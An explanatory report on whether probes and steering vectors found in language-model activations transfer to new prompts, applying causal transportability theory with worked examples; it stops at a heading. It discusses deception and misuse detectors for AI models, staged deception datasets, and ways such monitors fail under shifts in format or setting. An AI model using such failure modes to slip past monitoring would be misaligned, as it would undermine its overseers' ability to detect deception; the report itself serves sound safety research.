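# Do concept directions found on one set of prompts transfer to another?

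## Concept directions and how they are extracted from prompts

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers before it produces its next word. Some of these numbers vary with properties of the text, such as whether a statement is true, whether an answer is deceptive or whether the model will refuse a request. When this variation runs along a single line in the space of possible lists, researchers treat the line as a *concept direction*, a vector that represents the property. They use concept directions to detect a behaviour, by measuring how far a text lies along the line, and to change it, by shifting the model's numbers along the line as it writes. Researchers find each direction using a particular set of prompts but often apply it to very different ones, where it does not always work.

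### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of steps called *layers*. Each layer produces a vector at each token position, typically several thousand numbers long, called the *activation* at that layer and position. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations.

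Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, which is called the residual stream. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once, notes that editing the stream changes what the model does because the model computes its next token from it. Information also moves between positions, but only forwards, so the activation over a word can reflect earlier words but not later ones.

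Anyone who wants a direction for truth must therefore choose where in the model to look. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made this choice by experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced single activations with those from the matching true statement about Toronto, and measured how far each swap moved the model's output from "false" to "true". Swaps affected the output in three places: over the city's name, over the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the point where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark computed their directions at the end of the statement, where the model had processed the whole sentence.

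### Why a concept might be a direction

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the appeal of the idea that concepts correspond to directions to word embeddings, which predate today's models and represent each word as a vector. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests that one direction represents the change from female to male. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the further an activation extends along the furriness direction, the more strongly the model represents the input as furry. Each activation extends along thousands of such directions at once.

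Training can produce such a direction even when that isn't an explicit objective. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear beside other true statements, and false beside false. Separating true statements from false ones helps a model predict later tokens in such text. The model first memorised individual facts and then, over a much longer period, learned to separate true from false linearly. The group found a similar pattern in full-sized models. Other concept directions could form this way, but not all of them necessarily do.

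Some concepts are not represented as single directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. The weak hypothesis is hard to refute because it covers only some features, but for the same reason it gives little basis for predicting how a model represents a new concept. Even the word-embedding results depended on the test. One well-known set of embeddings solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. On that view, "the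 truth direction" means a direction for one definition of truth, at one place in one model, on one dataset.

### Computing a direction from contrasting prompts

The commonest recipe needs two sets of texts, one that exhibits the concept and one that does not. The researcher runs the model on both, collects the activations at the chosen layer and position, averages each set and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

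The *difference of means* method computes a concept's direction as θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean activation over texts with the concept and μ⁻ is the mean over texts without it. For example, if activations had two entries instead of thousands, and true statements averaged (4, 3) and false ones (1, 2), the direction for truth would be (3, 1).

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, so researchers try to make them alike in everything but the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reuse a design for deception from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. A system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation, describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The user then asks for a fact, and the researchers insert the same true statement as the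 assistant's reply in both versions. They cut off its last five words so that the reply could still end in a lie. They collect activations only over the reply, because the system prompt contains the words "honest" and "deceptive" and a direction computed there might capture only those words.

Careful pairing reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because anything that differs consistently between the two sets enters the direction, whether or not it belongs to the concept. In Apollo's design, the deceptive version may differ in intent, but it also gives the model an unusual character to play. Researchers call this kind of extra difference a *nuisance feature*. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) guard against a simple nuisance feature, the letter of the answer. They use contrastive activation addition, which takes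 the difference of means over multiple-choice questions at the token for the chosen option. They randomise whether the wanted answer is A or B, because the vector might otherwise represent the letter.

*Logistic regression* is the main alternative to the difference of means. It fits weights w and an offset b so that w · x + b is high for activations x with the concept and low for the rest. The direction w is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two classes. Marks and Tegmark consider a case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature, equally common in true and false statements, lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. The difference of means still points along truth, but logistic regression gives a direction tilted away from truth, which cancels the other feature and separates these examples better. The tilt helps only if the other feature keeps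 varying in the same way, so Marks and Tegmark add an equivalent correction to their difference-of-means probe only when the test statements come from the same dataset.

### Reading with a direction and steering with it

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept from activations. A linear probe scores an activation by taking its dot product with the direction, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. With the direction (3, 1), a new statement whose activation is (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11. To turn scores into decisions, the researcher also needs a *threshold*, a score above which the probe classes the concept as present. The point halfway between the two class means in this example scores 10, so a threshold of 10 would class the new statement as true.

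A probe's score rarely measures one concept alone. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) write an activation as a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the text and aⱼ is the vector that represents it. A probe vector b for the first feature then returns the intended term, z₁(b · a₁), plus a term zⱼ(b · aⱼ) for every other feature, which they call interference. They prove that a layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions and still keep interference small if few features are present at once. New prompts can still distort a probe's scores by introducing a feature that never varied in the original prompts, because fitting the probe could not correct for that feature's interference.

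A probe scores each token, but a text usually needs a single classification, so the probe also needs a *pooling rule* to combine the token scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares several rules, including the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, and an "attention" rule that learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

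To change behaviour instead of detecting it, the researcher adds the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

The activation is h, the *steering vector* is v, and the multiplier α is the *steering strength*. In the small example, a strength of 1 moves the average false statement, at (1, 2), onto the average true one, at (4, 3). Bajwa and Poesio scale all their vectors so that a strength of 1 equals the gap between the class averages. Without such a convention, the number is hard to interpret, because the typical size of activations varies across layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also expresses strength relative to the usual size of the residual stream at the steered layer. The layer must also be chosen. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on validation data and chose layer 13 in one model and layer 21 in another.

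A probe finds an association between activations and a behavior, so steering along the direction it finds may not change that behavior. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives refusal as an example. Activations at some layer may predict refusal accurately because an earlier layer causes both those activations and the refusal. In that case, changing the later activations would not affect whether the model refuses.

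*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align, such as one from English prompts and one from Chinese prompts. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), it is 0.6. Random vectors in spaces of thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so chance alone would give a value near 0.

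### Measuring a detector without a threshold

Researchers mostly report a probe's quality as *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two deceptive texts score 11 and 9 and two honest texts score 10 and 6, the deceptive text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, and a lower value means the probe scores negative examples above positive ones more often than the reverse.

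AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that longer prompts lowered the first entry of every activation by 1. With the direction (3, 1), every score would drop by 3. The order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 10 would now catch nothing. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC for this reason, since no threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data. But running a detector requires a threshold, and a detector with a good AUROC can still miss many cases. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, but it caught only 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones when they allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of the rest.

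### How new prompts can differ from the old ones

Marks and Tegmark fit each probe on a random 80 per cent of a dataset and test it on the remaining 20 per cent. These *held-out* examples share the topic, template and labelling method of the training examples. They also contain the same nuisance features, so a probe that relies on one will still pass. A harder test uses a different kind of example. The *source* is the *prompt distribution* on which a researcher found a direction, and the *target* is the one on which the direction will be used. *Transfer* means that the direction works on the target without refitting on target labels. Joshi and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers use the causal theory of transportability, which addresses the same question in general form.

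Prompts can change in many respects:

- The topic. A direction from statements about cities may meet statements about the meanings of Spanish words.
- The language. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which concerns hostile instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads, trains probes in Chinese or English and tests them in the other.
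- The surrounding instructions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) varies what the model has to do with a statement, and Tan and colleagues insert text into the system prompt or the user's message.
- The answer format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before it tries any other way of encoding the answers.
- The length. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take probes from short prompts to very long ones.
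- The speaker. Bajwa and Poesio read deception only from the assistant's words, but high stakes from everyone's. It can also matter whether the model wrote the words of its own accord (*on-policy* text) or someone else wrote them or put them in its mouth (*off-policy* text).
- The setting. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, takes vectors from single-turn chat into agents, models that call software tools and act on the results over several turns.

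These changes usually occur together. An agent's prompt is longer than a chat message, contains descriptions of tools and imposes its own format, so if a direction fails to transfer to it, it is unclear which difference caused the failure.

### Why safety uses depend on transfer

Developers need concept directions to transfer because they have too few labelled examples of the behaviours that worry them most to fit a direction on those behaviours directly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Ordinary assistants have seldom deceived in this sense, so researchers place them in fictional scenarios that encourage it. It is unclear whether a model that plays a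 liar on request is deceiving anyone. The prompt may also change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is not a lie. A good score on a second staged dataset is therefore encouraging, but it does not establish that the direction transfers to deception that was not staged, since both datasets may share the same staging.

Misuse and other dangerous interactions raise a milder version of the problem. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write their training prompts, then tested the probes on data that included real conversations, which they were able to label. They did this partly to estimate how well a probe would work where genuine examples are scarce. Cost can also stop developers from training on the kind of prompts they want a probe to handle. Training directly on long prompts would have cost Kramár and colleagues more than ten times as much for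 similar results.

A probe or steering vector may fail on new prompts because its direction no longer separates the classes, in which case changing the threshold or steering strength won't help. The direction may also be sound but used with the wrong threshold or strength. A probe can rank every text correctly and still flag none of them, and a steering vector can point the right way but be too weak to matter or so strong that the text becomes incoherent. Recalibrating on a modest sample of the new prompts may be enough to fix either problem. Pooling can also fail on its own. If a very long document contains one harmful paragraph, that paragraph's tokens may score as high as usual while the mean over the whole document barely changes. This also lowers AUROC, so a researcher who looks only at pooled scores may discard a good direction. Steering requires a similar choice about which tokens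 receive the vector. Tan and colleagues add it at the last token, while Bajwa and Poesio add it at every token of the prompt and reply.

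## Transportability: when a causal finding may be applied to another population

Scientists who run trials on people, like researchers who fit concept directions, learn something from one group and want to apply it to another. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, distinguished two kinds of validity. *Internal validity* means that the treatment made a difference to the people in the experiment. *External validity* concerns the "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" to which the effect generalises. They thought nobody could ever completely determine where an effect generalises, and they warned that design features which improve one kind of validity often weaken the other.

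Their chapter lists twelve ways an experiment can mislead, four of which concern external validity. For example, a test before a lesson may make pupils more responsive to the lesson, so the result may not hold for pupils who did not take it.

Half a century later, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that the literature still consisted mainly of such "threats". Researchers had described many ways that applying a result to another population could go wrong, but hardly any *licensing assumptions*, meaning conditions that would justify applying it if true. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that this is partly because citing a threat looks prudent, whereas researchers who state an assumption seem to endorse it and give critics something definite to attack. Researchers therefore "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Threats are also easier to express,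 since a warning that two cities differ can be written in plain English, but a licensing assumption needs a formal language for how they differ.

Pearl and Bareinboim address transportability when researchers can run experiments in the source population but can only observe the target. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transportability, which concerns applying a finding to a different population, from *generalisability*, which concerns applying a finding from a sample to the population it came from.

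### Interventions and selection diagrams

Suppose older people seek a treatment more often than younger people and also respond to it differently. Comparing those who took the treatment with those who didn't would then mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of age. A randomised trial avoids this because researchers assign the treatment at random. In causal inference, P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happened to take treatment x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if researchers gave x to everyone.

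A *structural causal model* makes the second expression precise. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and background factors outside the model. In the example, age depends only on background factors, treatment depends on age, and the outcome depends on both age and treatment. The operation do(x) replaces the equation for treatment with treatment = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. A *causal diagram* shows the model as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

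A *selection diagram* starts from a causal diagram that both populations share and adds extra nodes, usually drawn as squares, called *selection nodes*. Pearl and Bareinboim draw an arrow from a selection node to each variable whose equation or background factors might differ between the populations. Where they omit the arrow, they assume that the same process determines the variable in both populations, though its distribution may still differ. Suppose older people are more likely to take a treatment, and people of any given age make the same choice in two cities. If one city has older residents, a larger share of them will take the treatment. Age then needs a selection node, but treatment does not.

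Most of the risk therefore lies in the arrows that an analyst omits. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, since the analyst has to judge two populations instead of one. An analyst who knew nothing could put a selection node on every variable, but that would treat the populations as having no mechanism in common and make the source experiment useless. Hidden causes make it easy to omit an arrow. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) considers an unobserved cause that acts on two variables and is more common in one population than in the other. Both variables then need a selection node, even if the analyst had only one of them in mind.

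### Three variables that differ between Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the method with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P′ for probabilities in New York. A variable Z is distributed differently in the two cities, and how to handle the difference depends on what Z is.

In the simplest case Z is age. New Yorkers are older, age influences the effect of the treatment, and the only selection node points to age. The effect at a given age is then the same in both cities, and the *transport formula* is

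P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P′(z)

where the sum runs over the age groups. The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's population records.

Suppose, for example, that the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among the young and by 30 among the old. Los Angeles is 70 per cent young and 30 per cent old, so the average effect there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points. New York is 40 per cent young and 60 per cent old, so its average effect is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points. Applying the Los Angeles average to New York would underestimate the effect by 6 points, even though the trial was faultless. Age is an *effect modifier* here, a feature of the context that changes the size of an intervention's effect.

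Now let Z be skill in the local language. Skill affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it goes along with age, which nobody has measured. Suppose the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply acquire the language earlier. The selection node then points to skill alone, and the Los Angeles result applies as it stands:

P′(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Reweighting by skill, in the way the age formula reweights by age, would give the wrong answer. In the invented example, if both cities are 70 per cent young, the true effect is 16 points in each. In Los Angeles, 60 per cent of people are skilled, half of them young and half old, and everyone else is young. The effect in the trial is therefore 20 points among the skilled and 10 among the unskilled. In New York, 80 per cent are skilled, because more of the young people there are. Reweighting gives 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10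 = 18 points, which is too high because a larger share of the skilled group is young in New York than in Los Angeles, and the effect in that group is 17.5 points instead of 20.

The result changes again if New York has more skilled residents because its population is older. If age and skill are related as they were in Los Angeles, where all of the old and three sevenths of the young are skilled, 65 per cent of New Yorkers must be old for 80 per cent to be skilled. The true effect is then 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 30 = 23 points. Neither formula gives this figure, and the researchers could not calculate it without measuring age.

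An analyst who had only the trial results and the rise in Z from 60 to 80 per cent could not tell which of these answers was right. The answer would be 18 if Z directly affected people's response, as age does, and either 16 or 23 if Z were a by-product of age, depending on why Z rose. Pearl and Bareinboim show that every distribution of treatment, outcome and Z that the language diagram can produce is also compatible with the age diagram, but the two diagrams require different formulas. They conclude that transportability is a causal notion and cannot be determined from statistics alone. The analyst would need to know what produced the difference, which more data of the same kind would not reveal.

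In the last example Z is a biological marker that lies between the treatment and the disease, such as cholesterol between a drug and heart disease. Here the treatment itself changes Z. The cities differ in how strongly the marker responds to the treatment, and the formula becomes

P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P′(z | x)

The weights are now based on marker levels among New Yorkers who take the treatment, not across the whole city. Suppose 90 per cent of treated patients recover if the marker falls and 60 per cent recover if it does not. If the marker falls in 80 per cent of treated patients in Los Angeles, 84 per cent of all treated patients there recover. If it falls in half of treated patients in New York, the formula predicts that 75 per cent of all treated patients there will recover.

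This formula uses ordinary observations from New York instead of an experiment there, so it also assumes that no hidden factor influences both who takes the treatment and their marker level. If one did, the marker levels of people who chose the treatment would partly reflect that factor, not just the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim note that a second trial in New York, measuring only how the marker responds to treatment, would remove the need for this assumption but cost more.

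### The definition and the do-calculus test

Pearl and Bareinboim generalize these examples into a definition. An effect in the target is *transportable* if the source observations, the source experiments and the target observations together determine its value, given the selection diagram. If two models that fit the diagram match on all three but give different values for the effect, the effect is not transportable.

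They find out whether a formula exists by using the *do-calculus*, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). The first lets the analyst add or drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome given everything else in the expression. The second replaces an action with an observation, so that do(x) becomes x, when nothing confounds x and the outcome. The third drops an action that has no effect on the outcome. Whether a rule applies depends only on which paths in the diagram connect the variables.

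To apply the rules across populations, let s mean "in New York". The effect of interest is then P(y | do(x), s), and it is transportable if the rules can turn it into an expression in which s and do(x) never occur in the same term. A term with s but no do(x) describes observations in New York, which the researchers have. A term with do(x) but no s describes the Los Angeles experiment, which they also have. For the age example, the derivation takes two lines:

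P(y | do(x), s) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, s) P(z | do(x), s)

= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s)

The first line uses ordinary probability to split the population by age. In the second line, s disappears from the first factor because the city affects the outcome only through age, which is already held fixed. The do(x) disappears from the other factor because treating people does not change their age. The result is the age formula.

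The same reasoning shows that some differences between populations don't matter. If New Yorkers differ only in being more willing to take the treatment, the only selection node points to treatment. The researchers can ignore it because randomisation in the trial already removed the influence of people's own choices on who was treated.

An analyst who fails to find a derivation may simply have overlooked one. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) proved *completeness*, meaning that the do-calculus and ordinary probability can derive a formula for any average effect P′(y | do(x)) that is transportable. Their algorithm finds the formula by breaking the effect into parts. It takes each part from the source experiments if possible, and otherwise tries to compute it from target observations alone. It returns either a correct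 formula or the piece of the diagram that makes a formula impossible.

The completeness of the rules does not protect against an incorrect diagram. If the analyst has wrongly left out a selection node, the algorithm will return a formula that follows from the diagram but gives the wrong result for New York.

### When no transport formula exists

The smallest case in which transport fails has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden factor that influences both, and a selection node on the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that transport is impossible here by constructing two models that fit all the available data equally well.

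In both models the hidden factor is a fair coin, and people take the treatment exactly when their coin shows heads. In the source population, both models produce the outcome only in treated people with tails and untreated people with heads. The models differ only in the target population, where one produces the outcome only in treated people with heads and untreated people with tails, and the other produces it in everyone.

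People in the target follow their coins, so researchers who only observe them will never see a disagreement, and will see the outcome in everyone whichever model is true. The source experiments cannot distinguish the models either, because the models are identical there, and a larger sample would not help. But if a government treated the whole target population, the outcome would occur in half of the people under one model and in all of them under the other.

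The failure depends on both the hidden factor and the difference between the populations. Without the hidden factor, the researchers could estimate the effect directly in the target population by comparing people who took the treatment with people who did not, even though the outcome mechanism differs. Bareinboim and Pearl show that transport can also fail when the selection node points to a variable upstream of the outcome, if hidden causes link the variables. More generally, they prove that an average effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains none of the structures they call *s-hedges*.

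Felekis and colleagues point out that a verdict of "not transportable" gives a practitioner little guidance. Their example is a respiratory therapy tested in city hospitals and now meant for a rural region. If income affects both who gets the therapy and how well they recover, and nobody has recorded it, there may be no exact formula for the rural effect, even though the city trial surely provides some information about it. The theory also gives no answer when nobody has collected data in the rural region, because even a valid formula contains quantities that someone has to measure there.

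Felekis and colleagues propose reporting an interval instead. The analyst states which mechanisms may differ and by how much, and the method computes a range that contains the target effect for every population within those limits. In tests on synthetic data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect once the allowed shift was as large as the real one. The analyst has to judge how different a mechanism could be rather than whether it is the same. This is often easier, but the analyst must still do it before seeing the target population.

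### The dispute over effects that vary between populations

In *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, Huitfeldt (2019) raises a more basic objection from epidemiology, accepting the mathematics but arguing that selection diagrams discard something valuable. Doctors usually carry over the size of an effect, such as a drug halving the risk. With a selection diagram, the researcher must instead carry over the whole distribution of outcomes among treated people, which depends on everything that influences the outcome, including much that has nothing to do with the drug.

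Suppose a trial in men finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. Huitfeldt argues that to extend this finding to women using a selection diagram, researchers would have to know and measure every cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes, which seems absurd for a treatment that did nothing. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects to a target* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with a case where researchers need to measure much less. The side effects of codeine may differ between Norway and Japan because one country has more people with certain variants of a gene that affects how the body processes the drug. If the relative risk is the same for people with the same variant, researchers need to measure only that gene and can ignore all other causes of those symptoms.

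An effect size is difficult to apply to another population because it can be measured in several ways, which can give different predictions. Huitfeldt imagines a trial of Russian roulette in Russia, in which 1 per cent of the control group and 18 per cent of the players die within a year. In Norway, where nobody plays, 0.5 per cent of people die each year. The players' risk of death was 18 times the control group's, and applying that ratio to Norway predicts a death rate of 9 per cent if people there played. The players' survival rate was about five sixths of the control group's, and applying that ratio instead predicts a death rate of about 17 per cent. The second prediction is better because five sixths of the chambers in the revolver are empty. Huitfeldt concludes that researchers should look for the measure that corresponds to something in the mechanism and then control for whatever changes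 it, such as the number of chambers.

Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, replied with the same Russian roulette example, set in Los Angeles and New York. In Los Angeles, 17.5 per cent of players and 1 per cent of non-players die. New York forbids the game and has a death rate of 5 per cent. In the simplest selection diagram, the game causes death, and a selection node points to death because the death rates differ. No New Yorker plays, so there are no observations of players there to use in place of the Los Angeles data, and the diagram supports no prediction for New York. Cinelli and Pearl think this is the right result, because the diagram shows that mortality differs between the cities but not that the difference is unrelated to the game.

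They then add that knowledge in a new diagram with two separate causes of death, poor health and bad luck in the game. The selection node points only to health. They also assume that a person dies if their health fails, or if they play and have bad luck. Under these assumptions, the game kills the same share of people who would otherwise survive in both cities. In Los Angeles this share is (17.5 − 1) / 99, or one sixth. In New York, 5 per cent would die anyway and the game would kill a sixth of the other 95 per cent, for a total of 20.8 per cent.

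The two sides agree on the arithmetic and on most of the reasoning. Cinelli and Pearl accept Huitfeldt's complaint that a standard selection diagram does not yield the result, but reply that the diagram is a starting point to which analysts can add constraints on the mechanisms. Pearl and Bareinboim had already allowed for this in 2014, when they described their theorems as a worst-case analysis in which any variable may modify any effect, and noted that stronger assumptions would allow more findings to be transferred. Adding such constraints still requires detailed knowledge, and few treatments work in as simple and well-understood a way as a revolver.

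One practical advantage of the explicit model over a bare effect measure is that the analyst can relax an assumption and see how the result changes. If the game might save some people who would otherwise have died, the New York figure is no longer a single number, but it must still lie between 16.8 and 20.8 per cent.

A further trial can also expose a false assumption. Cinelli and Pearl add a trial in Chicago, where 25 per cent of players and 10 per cent of non-players die. Together with the Los Angeles results, these figures imply that the game kills one sixth of would-be survivors and that it saves nobody, which the analyst no longer has to assume. If only 5 per cent of Chicago's non-players had died, the equations would have produced a negative probability, showing that the game's effects differed between the two cities.

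Cinelli and Pearl also tried the method on real trials of vitamin A for young children in Indonesia. Among children who received no supplement, 98.9 per cent survived in Aceh but only 95.4 per cent in West Java, so the survival rate of treated children in Aceh could not be applied directly to West Java. Assuming that vitamin A causes no deaths, they predicted from the Aceh trial that 96.7 per cent of treated children in West Java would survive. The actual figure was 96.8 per cent. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because the 95 per cent interval around the prediction, 95.6 to 97.5 per cent, began just above West Java's survival rate without treatment.

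In the model, all deaths result from diseases that vitamin A might prevent, such as severe measles and diarrhoea. If children also die of causes that the vitamin cannot affect, it may prevent a different share of deaths in each place, even if those other causes are equally common in both. Cinelli and Pearl therefore advise caution in applying the results where measles and diarrhoea are not the main causes of child deaths.

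## What a probe and a steering vector each assume when the prompts change

For a concept direction, the source and target populations consist of prompts instead of people. Joshi and colleagues ask, as an example, whether a steering vector that makes a model honest on one kind of prompt would work on other kinds. They remark that interpretability researchers have largely not yet adopted the theory that could answer this question. They leave working out the answer to future research, so the derivation below, from selection diagrams to a list of assumptions, is this report's own. The numbers in its two worked examples are illustrative.

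### Association and intervention

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals by Pearl's *causal ladder*, which ranks questions by the kind of evidence they need. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether certain activations accompany refusal. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt that tricked it into complying. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

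A claim based on a probe belongs on the lowest rung of the causal ladder. Its *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer the question, is how the score w · h varies with the label, where w is the probe's direction and h is the activation. A steering claim belongs on the middle rung. Its estimand is how the output changes under do(h := h + αv), which adds the steering vector v, scaled by α, to the activation and lets the later layers run as usual.

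Adding a steering vector shifts the activation instead of setting it to a fixed value, so its effect can depend on the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the change in the model's next-token scores as αJ(x)v, where v is the steering vector and α is its strength. The matrix J(x) gives the sensitivity of those scores to each entry of the activation on prompt x. Because the later layers are not linear, J varies with the prompt, and there is no general reason to expect a vector to have the same effect on every prompt.

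### Where the selection node goes

At a given layer, the causal diagram of a language model is a short chain in which the prompt determines the activation and the activation determines the output, apart from any randomness in sampling. The weights fix both steps, and a frozen model has the same weights whether it processes a chat message or an agent's transcript, so neither step needs a selection node. The selection node points to the prompt because the two populations differ in which prompts occur.

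Labelling happens outside the model and can also differ between source and target. If different groups of people decide what counts as deceptive in the source and the target, the label needs its own selection node. If a developer trains the model further between source and target, the weights change, so the activation and the output also need selection nodes.

With the selection node on the prompt alone, a transport formula for steering follows at once:

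P′(y | do(h := h + αv)) = Σ P(y | do(h := h + αv), x) P′(x)

The sum runs over prompts, just as the formula for Los Angeles and New York summed over age groups. This sum is correct but nearly useless, because the source experiment measures the effect only on source prompts, and few target prompts will be among them. To use it, a researcher must replace the full prompt x with a few features z, such as topic and format, and assume, with no guarantee from the weights, that the effect is the same on average for prompts with the same features.

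A researcher who has the model's weights and some target prompts can test a steering vector by running the steered model on those prompts. Inferring the vector's effect from other prompts matters when the target prompts do not exist yet, or when nobody can reliably judge whether the output shows the behaviour. The same holds for a probe, since scoring new prompts is easy but labelling them may take a lot of work.

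### The assumptions behind transfer

Five assumptions follow from the diagram and the two estimands:

- Source and target involve the same concept, and the labellers apply it alike. If "deceptive" means playing a part in one and planning a fraud in the other, the results concern two concepts.
- The concept shifts activations along the direction with the same sign and by a comparable amount. If the sign flips, the probe ranks texts backwards, as some deception probes do on other deception datasets. If the shift shrinks, other variation drowns it out.
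- The direction contains no nuisance feature, or the nuisance feature accompanies the concept in the target as it did in the source.
- For steering, researchers have measured the effect modifiers, and the source includes every context that occurs in the target.
- The probe's threshold or the vector's steering strength still fits.

A nuisance feature changes a probe's scores for reasons unrelated to the concept, and a steering vector that contains it changes that feature along with the behaviour. Effect modifiers matter only for steering, because a probe isn't used to predict the effect of changing the activation. Recalibration can fix a wrong probe threshold or steering strength, but the other failures require a new direction or new experiments.

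### A probe that relies on format

Suppose a concept is present in half of all prompts. Let c be +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and let f be +1 for questions and −1 for instructions. The model represents format twice as strongly as the concept, so the activation is (c, 2f). In the source prompts, c and f are equal in 90 per cent of cases.

The mean activation is (1, 1.6) for prompts with the concept, because 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6, and (−1, −1.6) for the rest. The difference of means therefore points along w = (1, 1.6), and a prompt's score is c + 3.2f. Now suppose that format disagrees with the concept in 90 per cent of target cases:

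| Concept | Format | Score | Share of its class in the source | Share of its class in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | +1 | 4.2 | 90% | 10% |
| Present | −1 | −2.2 | 10% | 90% |
| Absent | +1 | 2.2 | 10% | 90% |
| Absent | −1 | −4.2 | 90% | 10% |

A positive example outscores a negative one if it scores 4.2, or if it scores −2.2 and the negative scores −4.2. In the source this happens with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, so the AUROC is 0.99. In the target the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, so the AUROC is 0.19. If format and concept were unrelated in the target, the AUROC would be 0.75. The model is the same throughout, and the direction (1, 0), which ignores format, would have an AUROC of 1 on all of these sets.

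Held-out examples from the source would also give about 0.99. A different fitting method might avoid the problem. Logistic regression would find (1, 0) here, because the exceptions in the source show that format is unnecessary, but this works only because the example has no noise. Adding random noise with a variance of 1 to both entries makes the concept harder to read, so format becomes useful. The Fisher discriminant, which maximises the separation between classes relative to the spread within them, is then (1, 0.66), with an AUROC of 0.46 in the target.

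A researcher with only unlabelled target prompts could tell that something had changed, because most scores would be 2.2 or −2.2 instead of 4.2 or −4.2. But the scores would shrink in the same way if the model represented both concept and format about half as strongly in the target and the two still agreed, and the AUROC would then remain 0.99. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher needs labels or knowledge of how format relates to the concept in the target.

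### Accurate probes that rest on correlates

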